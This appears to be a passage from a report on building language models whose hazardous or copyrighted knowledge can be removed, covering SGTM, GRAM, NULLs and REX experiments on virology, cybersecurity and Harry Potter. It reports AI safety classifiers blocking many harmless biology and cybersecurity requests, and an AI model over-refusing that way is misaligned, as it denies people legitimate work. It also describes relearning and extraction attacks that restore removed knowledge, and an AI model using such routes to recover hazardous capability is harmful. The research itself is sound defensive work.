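One training run could in principle produce both a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else, but the settings that removed biology best left even the full model poor at biology. Its compute penalty on the subject was already 85 percent before the deletion, which raised it only to 99 percent. Much of SGTM's success at removal therefore came from preventing the model from learning biology well in the first place.

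Shilov and colleagues made the full model more useful by loosening the masks. They reserved 256 neurons per layer instead of 64, and let biology articles also train the embeddings and the MLP output weights. With these changes, the penalty before the deletion was 30 percent on biology and 3 percent on related subjects, and the model did slightly better than an ordinary one on general subjects.

After the deletion, the biology penalty was 88 percent, compared with 95 percent for the weak filter. The reduced model kept more biology than a filtered one, but the full model had learned the subject much better. Roland and colleagues later made this trade-off adjustable by setting how often text on a risky subject also trains the shared parameters.

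## GRAM lets one model switch risky subjects on and off

Shilov and colleagues removed a single subject from each model. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which gives each of several risky subjects its own removable part of the network. A developer can train the model once and then choose which subjects each version keeps. The research took place at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

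GRAM is meant to let AI companies control access to each capability separately. Companies already vet some users and give them less restricted models, but Roland and colleagues point out that this access is set for whole models and whole accounts, so a user gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker across the board. With GRAM, a vaccine laboratory could use a version with specialized knowledge of virology but not of cybersecurity. This would follow the computer security principle of least privilege, under which users get only the permissions their work requires.

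### A shared core and one module per subject

GRAM adds small modules to every MLP layer of a Transformer, one for each risky subject. The layer's ordinary neurons form the core, which is always active. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + m_1 E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + m_2 E_2(h_{\text{in}}) + \cdots$$

where $E_1$ is the first module and $m_1$ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. A module can rely on the core for basic language, which a DEMix expert has to learn for itself. GRAM has no learned router. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which modules run. After training, the developer sets the switches.

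When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module run and the other modules are off. Every batch of papers updates the virology module. Only some batches also update the core, attention heads and embeddings, which stay frozen for the rest.

General text always trains the core. For some general batches, the training program also switches on one randomly chosen module and trains it on the same text. This prepares the core to work well with or without a module switched on.

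| Setting | What it controls | Value for stories | Value for the 800-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread | Chance that a batch on a risky subject also trains the core | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | Chance that a general batch runs with a random module on | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Auxiliary factor | How often training draws on a risky subject, relative to its natural share of the data | 1 | 3 (4 for Lisp code) |

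### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score each model by how much of an ordinary model's training would give the same loss. They train an ordinary model on all the data, measure its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way, and fit the curve

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for that subject. Reading the curve backward converts a loss $\ell$ into a number of steps, $L^{-1}(\ell)$. The compute ratio is then

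$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the tested model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}$$

Suppose the ordinary model has a loss of 3.00 on virology papers after 10,000 training steps, and its curve has $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s_0 = 0$. If another model has a loss of 3.15, the ordinary model reached that loss after $10{,}000 \times (3.00/3.15)^{10}$ steps, or about 6,100. The other model's compute ratio is therefore 0.61, which means that its 5 percent higher loss corresponds to 39 percent less training.

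Shilov and colleagues used a similar measure, the compute penalty, where a penalty of 5 percent corresponds to a ratio of 0.95. But they fitted their curve to finished models of different sizes, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

A model trained without any virology papers still scores above 0 on virology, because general text teaches grammar and a good deal of science. So the realistic target for a removed subject is the score of a model trained on data with that subject filtered out.

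### Forgetting four kinds of children's story

The first experiment used two million short children's stories, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues treated the first four topics in alphabetical order as the risky subjects: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 topics served as general text. Their model had 26 million parameters, and each module contained about 6 percent of them.

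For comparison, they trained five filtered models from scratch. One learned only the general stories, and each of the others also learned one of the four topics. They also tried three cheaper methods:

- LoRA adapters. They trained a model on general stories, froze it, and trained a separate adapter on each topic.
- Full fine-tuning. They made a copy of the general model for each topic and trained all of the copy's weights further.
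- MaxEnt. This post-hoc unlearning method starts from a model trained on everything and pushes its predictions on forget data toward giving every token the same probability.

The table shows compute ratios averaged over the five versions that each method produced. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 128 text sequences from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
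|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering scored within the margin of error of each other in every column. MaxEnt removed less to begin with, and nearly everything it did remove came back in the relearning test.

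LoRA and full fine-tuning had the lowest scores on removed topics, but they also did worse on general stories, so part of the difference is probably due to a weaker model overall. Every method except filtering was limited to the training budget of one ordinary model, so time spent on separate topics left less for the general model.

In one sample, the researchers asked each model to continue a story about a boy named Samuel, who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the GRAM model wrote that he met a small glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote that he saw tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model, which had learned only general stories, also wrote about a robot, which jumped out of a broom. Both robot stories were fluent, unlike the broken sentences that Cloud and colleagues got from their early story model.

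The settings affected the results as expected. When the topics never trained the core, scores were 0.69 on removed topics but only 0.88 on kept topics. When every batch trained the core, scores rose to 1.04 on kept topics but also to 0.89 on removed topics, and relearning raised the removed-topic score to 0.97. A developer can therefore choose how much removal to give up for a better full model.

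Core robustness also works best at a moderate value. When general text never ran with a module on, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off but 0.87 with one module on. When general text always ran with a module on, the core came to depend on the modules and scored only 0.79 with them off.

The researchers also increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the training data at 20 percent. Scores stayed near 0.88 on general stories and near 0.90 on kept topics. Scores on removed topics were between 0.65 and 0.74, rising modestly as the number of topics grew. The researchers attribute the rise to each module having less training text.

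### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Story topics carry no risk and have little specialist content. For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, mostly educational web pages and code. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a niche or private body of code. Each subject made up only 0.25% of the training text.

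The general text included 160 million tokens of scientific papers on other subjects, which the researchers had converted from PDF in the same way as the virology papers. Otherwise a module might have improved the virology score just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

GRAM, LoRA and full fine-tuning all scored about the same as filtering did on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. The methods differed more in the resources they required. Full fine-tuning, for example, needed a complete model for each version.

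| Method | Training compute for five versions | What the developer has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Five times an ordinary model | Five models |
| GRAM | Same as an ordinary model | One model with four modules |
| LoRA adapters | Same as an ordinary model | One model with four adapters |
| Full fine-tuning | Same as an ordinary model | Five models |
| MaxEnt | Same as an ordinary model | Five models |

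To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model for up to 200 passes on half a million tokens from each removed subject, about 1.3 percent of what an ordinary model had seen on that subject. GRAM and LoRA resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The test represents an attacker with limited means. The researchers expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore a subject even in a filtered model.

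Deleting GRAM's virology module removed about as much virology knowledge as filtering the training data did, which is surprising because the core had also learned from a lot of virology text. Anthropic describes the core's general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text, but in this experiment they were updated on about half of those batches. Training also used virology text three times as often as the ordinary model's training did, so by these settings the core learned from it about one and a half times as often as the ordinary model. Deletion probably still worked for the same reason as in absorption, since the module was on whenever the core learned from virology.

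The researchers also looked at which words became harder to predict after a deletion. In a sentence about the herpes virus, they were words such as "latency" and "viral", while grammar and ordinary vocabulary were almost unaffected. Sentences about cybersecurity and nuclear fission showed the same pattern. The researchers chose these sentences as illustrations, but the pattern fits the scores on general text, which hardly changed.

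A module can be partly on. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, the score on its subject rose steadily with that number, while general performance stayed the same. At full strength, the virology score was about 0.98. In principle, a developer could give some users partial access to a subject, but nobody has worked out what a user could do with, say, a virology module at half strength.

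### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of general text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computation, and the four subjects together always added 1 percent. To save computation, the researchers measured only the version that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. They ran each method three times at sizes below 2 billion parameters and once each at 2 billion and 5 billion.

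On removed subjects, GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every model size. The compute ratio on these subjects fell as the models grew for all three methods, both before and after relearning. The researchers suspect that a small model learns mostly general features of language from any text, and that a filtered model can learn these from the remaining text. A larger model would learn more that is specific to virology or nuclear physics, so it would lose more when that text is missing.

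The trend after relearning is partly due to the design of the test. The attacker had half a million tokens at every model size, while the training text on each subject grew to about 250 million tokens for the largest model. The attacker's data therefore fell from 1.3 percent of that amount at 800 million parameters to 0.2 percent at 5 billion.

The compute ratio also compares each model only with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. This matters for safety because the danger depends on what a model can help someone do.

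At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology, the subject it kept, rose well above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in their software. Each training step adds up the gradients from several small batches. In the smaller GRAM runs, the software chose which parts would learn for the whole group at once, which weakened the modules' training. The researchers had compensated by drawing on the risky subjects three or four times as often. For the 5-billion-parameter run, they changed the software to choose separately for each small batch but kept the extra training on risky subjects.

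They checked this explanation with single runs at 200 million parameters and no extra training on risky subjects. Changing the program raised GRAM's score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed its score on removed subjects, from 0.70 to 0.69. The removal result at 5 billion parameters is therefore probably sound, although it rests on one run. The virology score from that run can't show how well kept subjects do at larger sizes.

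The check also complicates the results for smaller models. Below 5 billion parameters, the filtered models also used the old program, but the ordinary model used the new one. At 200 million parameters, the old program alone lowered an ordinary model's score on the risky subjects to 0.76. GRAM's close match with filtering on kept subjects therefore depended partly on how much extra training the researchers gave its modules. They now think GRAM could match filtering without extra training if it used the new program.

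### Adapters on a frozen, filtered model

LoRA does about as well as GRAM when every document has a correct label, and it is simpler. A developer trains an ordinary model on filtered data, freezes it, and adds one adapter for each risky subject. In their comparison, Roland and colleagues gave the adapters as many parameters as GRAM's modules.

Adapters also guarantee that, with all of them off, the model is exactly the filtered model, whose weights were never trained on text labeled as risky. GRAM lacks this guarantee because its core has learned from such text, so the claim that it is like a filtered model depends on measurements.

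In another experiment, the researchers trained LoRA adapters under GRAM's rules and small MLP modules as adapters on a frozen model, all with 100 million parameters. The training method affected the results more than the form of the added part, which made little difference. GRAM's distinctive feature is therefore how it trains the modules alongside the core.

The conditions may have favored LoRA, because each subject had little text and the models saw most of it only once. Roland and colleagues cite earlier findings that low-rank adapters fall behind when they have more to learn. A company with billions of tokens on biology might need much larger adapters, or might do better with GRAM.

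### Combining modules

A user may need more than one restricted subject. For example, a biosecurity laboratory that also protects its own computers might want both virology and cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues tested this at 800 million parameters by turning on all four modules at once. GRAM's virology score was about the same as with the virology module alone. With LoRA, scores got worse in every category, including general text.

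The adapters probably interfered with one another because each had learned to correct the frozen model on its own, and their corrections don't necessarily add up to a good prediction. But GRAM's training never had all the modules on at the same time either, and the researchers have no clear explanation for why it did better. Core robustness may have helped, because it made the modules learn from general text and so discouraged them from disrupting the model's predictions on that text, but the researchers have not tested this.

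### Training with half the labels

The difference was larger when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters after removing the labels from half of the data. Filtering and LoRA treated all the unlabeled text as general text. GRAM ran unlabeled text through the core and all four modules, and all of them learned from it.

With every module deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the risky subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two scored 0.99, so a general loss of ability can explain only a small part of GRAM's lower ratio on the risky subjects.

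The researchers attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, which is also how Cloud and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues explained similar results. A LoRA adapter can't absorb anything from unlabeled papers, because the main model learns from them before the adapter exists.

To get this result, the researchers had to shrink the modules from 10 percent of the width of the ordinary model's MLP layers to 1.25 percent, and the core to 95 percent. They reported results only for the version with every module deleted, so the experiment doesn't show whether such small modules would give vetted users a good virology model.

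Their labels were also missing at random, regardless of content, which makes absorption easier. A real classifier makes systematic errors. For example, it might recognize journal articles on viruses but miss laboratory advice on a hobbyist forum. The missed text would then differ from the text that trained the module, and the core might learn more of it. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the topics they hope to study next.

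### Sixteen versions from one training run

A model with four modules that can each be switched on or off has $2^4 = 16$ possible versions. Filtering would need 16 training runs to produce them all, while GRAM needs one, as long as the modules work in combination. The published comparisons cover only six versions: all modules off, each module on by itself, and all four on.

A company could run one copy of the model for everyone and switch modules on according to each user's permissions. This is cheaper than running a separate model for a small group of virologists, because that model would sit idle much of the time. The company would still have to protect the full weights, because anyone who stole them would have every module. It could delete the risky modules before publishing a model's weights.

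Anthropic currently uses classifiers, rather than GRAM, to control what users can get from its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Both therefore contain the same knowledge. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

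Classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models that Fable's cybersecurity classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses out of caution. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests had been harmless. It continued to block virology and toxicology. With GRAM, someone would still have to draw such lines when deciding which texts belong to which module, but a user who got past the classifiers could get much less risky information from the model.

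When the research came out in July 2026, Anthropic said it had not used GRAM in any production model and was not sure it ever would. Nothing suggests this has changed. The November models still differ only in their safeguards, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in Anthropic's published summary of how it trains them.

### Obstacles to practical use

All of these experiments used models that had only learned to predict text. A commercial model goes through further training to follow instructions and behave well, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. If a developer did this training with the virology module on, for example, the core might learn from the module's answers. If the module was off, the model might not learn to use its virology knowledge in conversation.

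The largest model has 5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. The researchers warn that a production version would take significant effort and add complexity that companies may prefer to avoid. They measured only how well the models predict text. Text prediction usually tracks practical ability, but it can't show whether a model with the virology module off would fail at a dangerous laboratory task.

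Even without the virology module, a model might infer part of the subject on its own or learn it from papers in the prompt. A reader raised this problem in response to a forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues. Someone replied that removal would still help, because an attacker would have to supply a large amount of virology text, which the developer could detect. That defense works only while the developer runs the model, because a person who downloaded the weights could supply the text unobserved.

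GRAM also needs a separate module for each thing the developer might want to remove. This is manageable for a few broad subjects, and the story experiment went up to 20. But an author or publisher might want a model to forget one particular book.

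## NULLs can forget a single document or book

Natively unlearnable language models (NULLs) let a developer remove a single document or book without giving each one its own module. The documents share a pool of neurons, and each uses its own combination of them. The method grew out of research on memorization, including *Memorization Sinks*, in which Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to confine memorized text to known neurons.

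### Memorized stories are hard to cut out

Models tend to memorize text that appears many times in training. A developer could leave out the repeats, but repetition can also help a model learn rare kinds of text. Ghosal and colleagues wanted a model to benefit from the repeats without memorizing them word for word.

They first trained an ordinary 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 children's stories once each and on another 100 stories 128 times each. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons that stored the repeated stories. When used to remove those stories, one method damaged the model's predictions of new stories, and the other did less damage but left much of the memorization in place. The second method worked well, however, on random strings of tokens that a model had memorized. A model can memorize a natural story by reusing the features that help it predict other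 stories, but those features help little with a random string. For a simplified two-layer network, the researchers prove that training favors reusing general features because this requires smaller weights.

Next they reserved neurons in advance and masked gradients, much as Cloud and colleagues had done. Repeated stories trained only the reserved neurons in each MLP layer, and all other stories trained only the remaining, general neurons. The resulting model was much worse at predicting new stories than an ordinary one. Deleting the reserved neurons made it even worse, and the damage from deleting them grew as training went on. The reserved neurons had been active while the other stories trained the general neurons, so the general neurons came to depend on them.

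This was a hard test for gradient routing because repeated stories made up 39 percent of the training sequences, and Cloud and colleagues had found that the damage grows with the amount of routed data. Shilov and colleagues later dealt with the dependence by switching off the reserved part on retain data.

### Memorization sinks

Memorization sinks need no gradient masks. In the story experiment, 70 percent of the neurons in each MLP layer were shared and active for every sequence. The rest were sinks, and 30 percent of the sinks were active for each sequence. Each sequence's identifier determined which ones, so a repeated story used the same sinks every time. Training on a sequence did not update the sinks that were off. After training, the researchers deleted all the sinks.

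Deleting the sinks reduced memorization substantially but didn't eliminate it. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. After the sinks were deleted, the model trained with them had about 66 percent of the loss of a model that had not memorized those stories, and it predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model did. The researchers also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text mixed with 5,000 repeated stories. In these models, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

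The method also depends on recognizing repeats. The sinks still worked when 10 percent of the repeats had the wrong identifier, but they isolated much less when half did.

### Interference pushes peculiar facts into the sinks

The shared neurons learn from every sequence, including the repeated ones, so it is not obvious why they don't memorize the stories too. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by interference. Training on other text partly overwrites what the shared neurons learned from a story. In a simplified model, they show that after $m$ steps on other sequences, the score for the story's correct next token has fallen by at least

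$$\gamma\, m\, \epsilon\, c$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of a training step, $\epsilon$ is the smallest overlap between the story's activations and those of any other sequence, and $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives to any token. Shared neurons go through all $m$ steps. If a sink is active for only a fraction $p$ of the other sequences, it goes through about $pm$. Knowledge that many sequences have in common survives in the shared neurons because those sequences keep reinforcing it.

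A network with two weights shows how the fact ends up in the sink. Suppose the network reproduces a fact fully when a shared weight and a sink weight add up to 1. Both start at 0, and each training step on the document raises both by a quarter of the gap between their sum and 1. Training on other documents then halves the shared weight and leaves the sink weight unchanged, which completes one round. After one round, the shared weight is 0.13 and the sink weight is 0.25. After ten rounds, they are 0.03 and 0.88. The sink now supplies most of the answer, so each new step on the document has little error to correct and hardly raises the shared weight. If the sink is deleted at this point, only the shared weight's 0.03 remains.

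Two observations fit this account. When the researchers repeated one story every 40 steps, an ordinary model repeatedly learned and forgot it, with larger swings than a model with sinks. In the experiment with 100 repeated stories, the loss on those stories, measured with the sinks deleted, began to rise late in training. The shared neurons may have been losing what they had memorized earlier.

Independent evidence supports the account only for text that appears often in the training data. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied the Pythia family of open models. They found that updates from other text kept counteracting the memorization of passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, but found no such effect on average for memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer.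 The study covered only 32 passages of each kind per model and simulated the updates from saved checkpoints, but it leaves some doubt about whether interference alone would keep a rarely repeated document out of the shared neurons.

### A different mask for each of six million articles

A model with memorization sinks loses everything stored in them when training ends. NULLs, which the same researchers introduced in June 2026, keeps the sinks available so that the model can use what it learned from each source. A source is any unit the developer might need to remove, such as a document, a book or a group of web pages. Each source's identifier determines its mask, much as a seed determines the output of a random number generator.

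For a model of Wikipedia, the researchers used 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, with 100 sinks active for each article. Any one of those 100 has a 1 in 80 chance of also belonging to a second article, so two articles share on average

$$100 \times \frac{100}{8000} = 1.25 \text{ sinks}$$

Each sink is shared by roughly 75,000 of the 6 million or so articles, but the articles' combinations of sinks differ enough to limit interference. An update from one article can change all the shared neurons but, on average, only 1.25 of another article's 100 sinks.

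To forget an article, the developer stops using its mask, and the model uses the sinks of the most similar remaining article instead. The developer could delete one article's sinks, since articles share few of them and any other article would lose only 1.25 on average. But deleting the sinks of 100 articles would destroy about 72 percent of the pool. To forget many articles, the developer would therefore have to leave their sinks in the weights, and someone who had the weights and the rule for generating masks could presumably switch the knowledge back on. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) avoids this overlap by giving each training example its own deletable entry in an external memory.

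### Forgetting a Wikipedia article

The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the whole of Wikipedia and compared it with models retrained without a target article. They measured knowledge by the truth ratio, which shows how strongly a model prefers the right answer to wrong ones:

$$\text{truth ratio} = \frac{P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}}{\text{average of } P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|} \text{ over the wrong answers } w}$$

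Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the right answer and $|a|$ is its length in tokens. The exponents keep long answers from scoring lower just for their length. If a two-token right answer has a probability of 0.36, its adjusted value is 0.6. If the adjusted values of the wrong answers average 0.2, the truth ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the right answer's adjusted value is no higher than the wrong answers' average. *TOFU* (2024), the unlearning benchmark that introduced the measure, puts the wrong answers in the numerator, so a higher ratio there means less knowledge.

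The researchers divided the facts in each target article into unique, inferred and shared facts. In an article about a village, a unique fact might be the year its church burned down. An inferred fact might be the language people speak there, which a model could work out from articles about nearby villages. A shared fact also appears in other articles.

With the article's own sinks on, the model retained the article's unique facts. With the next closest article's sinks on instead, its truth ratio on those facts fell to about the level of the model retrained without the original article. Both models retained the inferred and shared facts.

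### The size of the pool

The researchers repeated the test on a quarter of Wikipedia, varying the size of the pool and the number of sinks per article. When they shrank the pool but kept the number of sinks per article the same, more articles shared each sink. The model then learned fewer unique facts, and slightly more of what it learned leaked into the shared neurons. When they increased the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 and enlarged the pool in proportion, the truth ratio on unique facts rose from about 1 to about 5.8 with the sinks on, but showed no consistent change with them off. Fifty sinks apparently gave an article very little room to store its unique facts.

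Separating the sources seems to do little harm to performance. NULLs matched an ordinary Transformer with the same number of parameters on facts specific to one article, and averaged 56.0 percent on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5 percent for the Transformer. But these benchmarks are a weak test for models of this size. On Winogrande, where each question has two possible answers, the models scored 53 and 51 percent, barely better than guessing.

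### Forgetting Harry Potter

To test a larger source, the researchers trained another 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web text into 5,000 groups by meaning, gave each group its own sinks, and treated the books as one more group. They trained a second model on the web text alone.

With the Harry Potter sinks turned off, the first model matched the model never trained on the books, both in its loss on them and in its truth ratio on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. Given the opening words of the first book, it generated text about a city council meeting. With the sinks turned on, it generated rambling sentences about Hogwarts and Madame Maxime, neither of which the prompt mentioned.

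The researchers then tried to recover the books from the model in two ways. First, they searched automatically for the shortest prompts that would make it reproduce passages from the books. With the sinks off, the passages were about as hard to extract as they were from the model that had never read the books. Second, they fine-tuned on part of the books and measured the loss on the rest. The loss fell about as fast with NULLs as it did in the model that had never read the books. For comparison, they applied negative preference optimization (NPO), a method used after training to make the text to be forgotten less probable, to an ordinary model. Fine-tuning reversed the effect of NPO within 10 steps. Unlike the tests on single articles, this fine-tuning test is direct evidence that the remaining active weights held little of the books.

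Post-hoc methods may fail partly because they change the wrong weights. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) used gradient masks to write invented people's details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, into known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving out the details but mostly missed the weights that stored them, and attacks could recover them. When the researchers gave a simple gradient-based method the locations of those weights, it erased the details and resisted the attacks. However, the masks scattered each group's data over randomly chosen individual weights, which may be harder to find than the places where ordinary training would store it.

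### Choosing the sources and the mask

A developer who uses NULLs has to define the sources before training. If each article is a source, removing everything one author wrote means finding all of that author's articles. If each publisher is a source, the developer can't remove one book without removing the publisher's others. The researchers suggest different units for different parts of the training data, but they don't yet know how to handle a request that fits none of these units. A person who wants a model to forget their address, for example, may appear in many documents that are mostly about something else.

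The model also has to choose a mask for each prompt. It converts the prompt into a vector and switches on the sinks of the source with the most similar vector. If it chooses the wrong source, it may be unable to use a fact it has stored. The main Wikipedia test always switched on the target article's own sinks, so it didn't measure how often the model would choose the right ones for a user. A question that compares two obscure villages might need the sinks of both articles, but the current method uses only one source at a time.

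Further training could also weaken the separation between sources. The researchers haven't tested whether a NULLs model keeps its sources separate after learning to follow instructions, and they haven't trained one with much more than 1 billion parameters.

### Removing a source and removing a subject

NULLs leaves a fact in place if enough other sources contain it. Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose of the removal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two goals that researchers often call by the same name. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, so the ideal result is a model retrained without them. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes the whole concept that the examples represent, so the ideal result is a model that never saw any example of it. If a developer has identified only 50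 of the 5,000 virology papers in the training data and successfully untrains the model on those 50, the model will still have learned from the other 4,950.

Triantafillou and colleagues class deleting a user's data as untraining and removing dangerous knowledge as unlearning. NULLs is designed for untraining, whereas GRAM's modules cover whole subjects.

Keeping shared facts is an advantage when the goal is to remove copyrighted text. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) explains that US copyright law protects an author's expression but not the facts or ideas in a work. If a model forgets a history book's sentences but still knows the dates of the battles, which other books also give, it has kept facts that the author doesn't own.

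But even perfectly removing a source may not prevent infringement. The same paper describes an image generator that was trained only on openly licensed pictures but could still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because some of the pictures were personal photographs that included the character. Similarly, if fans have quoted a passage from a novel on thousands of web pages, switching off the novel's sinks would probably leave the passage in the shared neurons.

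Keeping shared facts is a drawback when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge. A method for growing a virus might appear in a dozen papers and a textbook. Switching off the sinks for one paper would remove the details found only in that paper but leave the method, which the shared neurons could have learned from all thirteen texts.

A developer could instead treat all known virology texts as one source, as in the Harry Potter test. But a large scientific field has much more in common with the rest of the training data than seven novels do. NULLs also trains its shared neurons on every document, and Roland and colleagues found that GRAM's removal worked less well when every batch on a risky topic trained the core. Any virology paper the developer missed would train another source's sinks, and those sinks would stay available after the virology sinks were turned off.

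NULLs also can't help a developer whose model has already finished ordinary training.

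## REX moves hazardous knowledge inside a finished model

REX, short for "relocating into removable experts", gathers a model's hazardous knowledge in one place after ordinary training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to three open mixture-of-experts models. They added new experts to each model, trained the model to rely on them for hazardous text, and then deleted those experts.

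The models were Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Qwen3.5 has about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 have 256 experts in each of 40 layers, and Gemma 4 has 128 in each of 30. In all three, the router picks eight experts for each token, and every layer also has an MLP that is always active. The researchers ran separate experiments on biology and cybersecurity for each model, six in all. The forget data were collections of hazardous texts on each subject, and the general text came from educational web pages.

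### Copying the experts that hazardous text uses

REX first counts how often the router picks each expert on the two kinds of text. For expert $i$, it calculates

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens for which the router picks that expert. Suppose the router picks one expert for 30 percent of hazardous tokens and 28 percent of general ones, and another for 12 and 2 percent. The first expert processes more hazardous text, but it is busy with everything. The second has the larger difference, so REX would copy the second.

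In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their rows of the router, and these copies are the removable experts. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, also observed that forget data often activates a few experts far more than retain data does, which supports this choice. But Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons for one subject are spread over many experts, so eight copies per layer probably capture only part of what a model knows about that subject.

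REX then weakens the eight originals by multiplying their parameters by a fixed number, between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the experiment. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text, and the next stage would need much more training. Setting the originals' parameters to zero would severely damage the model's general abilities.

### Separate training for the copies and the originals

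The next stage trains the experts and the router on a mix of hazardous and general text. The attention heads, the embeddings and the always-active MLPs stay frozen. As in SGTM, the kind of text determines which parts can be active and which can be updated.

| Training text | Experts the router can pick | Experts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | Removable experts |
| General | Original experts only | Original experts |

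The router learns from both. The original experts get no training on hazardous text, so their knowledge of it should fade. REX relies on this kind of forgetting, which elastic weight consolidation was designed to prevent. But educational web pages presumably include some biology, which would slow the forgetting.

In four of the six experiments, the researchers set the removable experts' learning rate to zero at this stage, so hazardous text trained only the router and the removable experts kept their copied weights. The removable experts learned only in the biology experiments on Intern-S2 and Gemma 4. REX therefore moves knowledge mostly by copying experts and weakening the originals, and much less by training the copies.

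This stage took about 270 million tokens for biology on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and about 12 million for cybersecurity, very few compared with training such a model from scratch.

### Two losses for the router

After training, nobody labels users' text, so the router has to send hazardous text to the removable experts by itself. It also has to keep general text away from those experts, or deleting them would damage general abilities. REX adds two terms to the loss to train this routing.

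The mass loss concerns how much weight the router gives to the removable experts. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of the eight chosen experts' total weight that goes to removable experts. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the mass loss is

$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} 6\,\max(0,\; 0.75 - \bar z) & \text{on hazardous text} \\ \max(0,\; \bar z - 0.02) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

If the removable experts get half of the weight on hazardous text, the loss is $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$. It falls to zero once they get three quarters. On general text, the loss is zero if they get at most 2 percent.

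A limit on total weight doesn't stop the router from picking a removable expert and giving it a tiny weight. The rank loss therefore looks at the order of the router's scores on general text:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \text{average over tokens of } \max\left(0,\; 0.1 - (s_8 - h)\right)$$

Here $h$ is the highest score of any removable expert and $s_8$ is the eighth-highest score among the original experts. If $s_8$ is 2.00 and $h$ is 1.95, the removable expert would not be selected, but the loss is 0.05. The loss is zero when $h$ is 1.90 or lower. REX multiplies this loss by 30 before adding it to the total.

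This training raised the removable experts' share of the weight from 17–27 percent to 65–76 percent on biology texts, and from 15–22 percent to 35–47 percent on cybersecurity texts. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller cybersecurity shares to shorter training. The separation was also imperfect on general text, where the removable experts still got 20 percent of the weight in the biology experiment on Intern-S2, ten times the intended limit.

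### Deletion and cleanup

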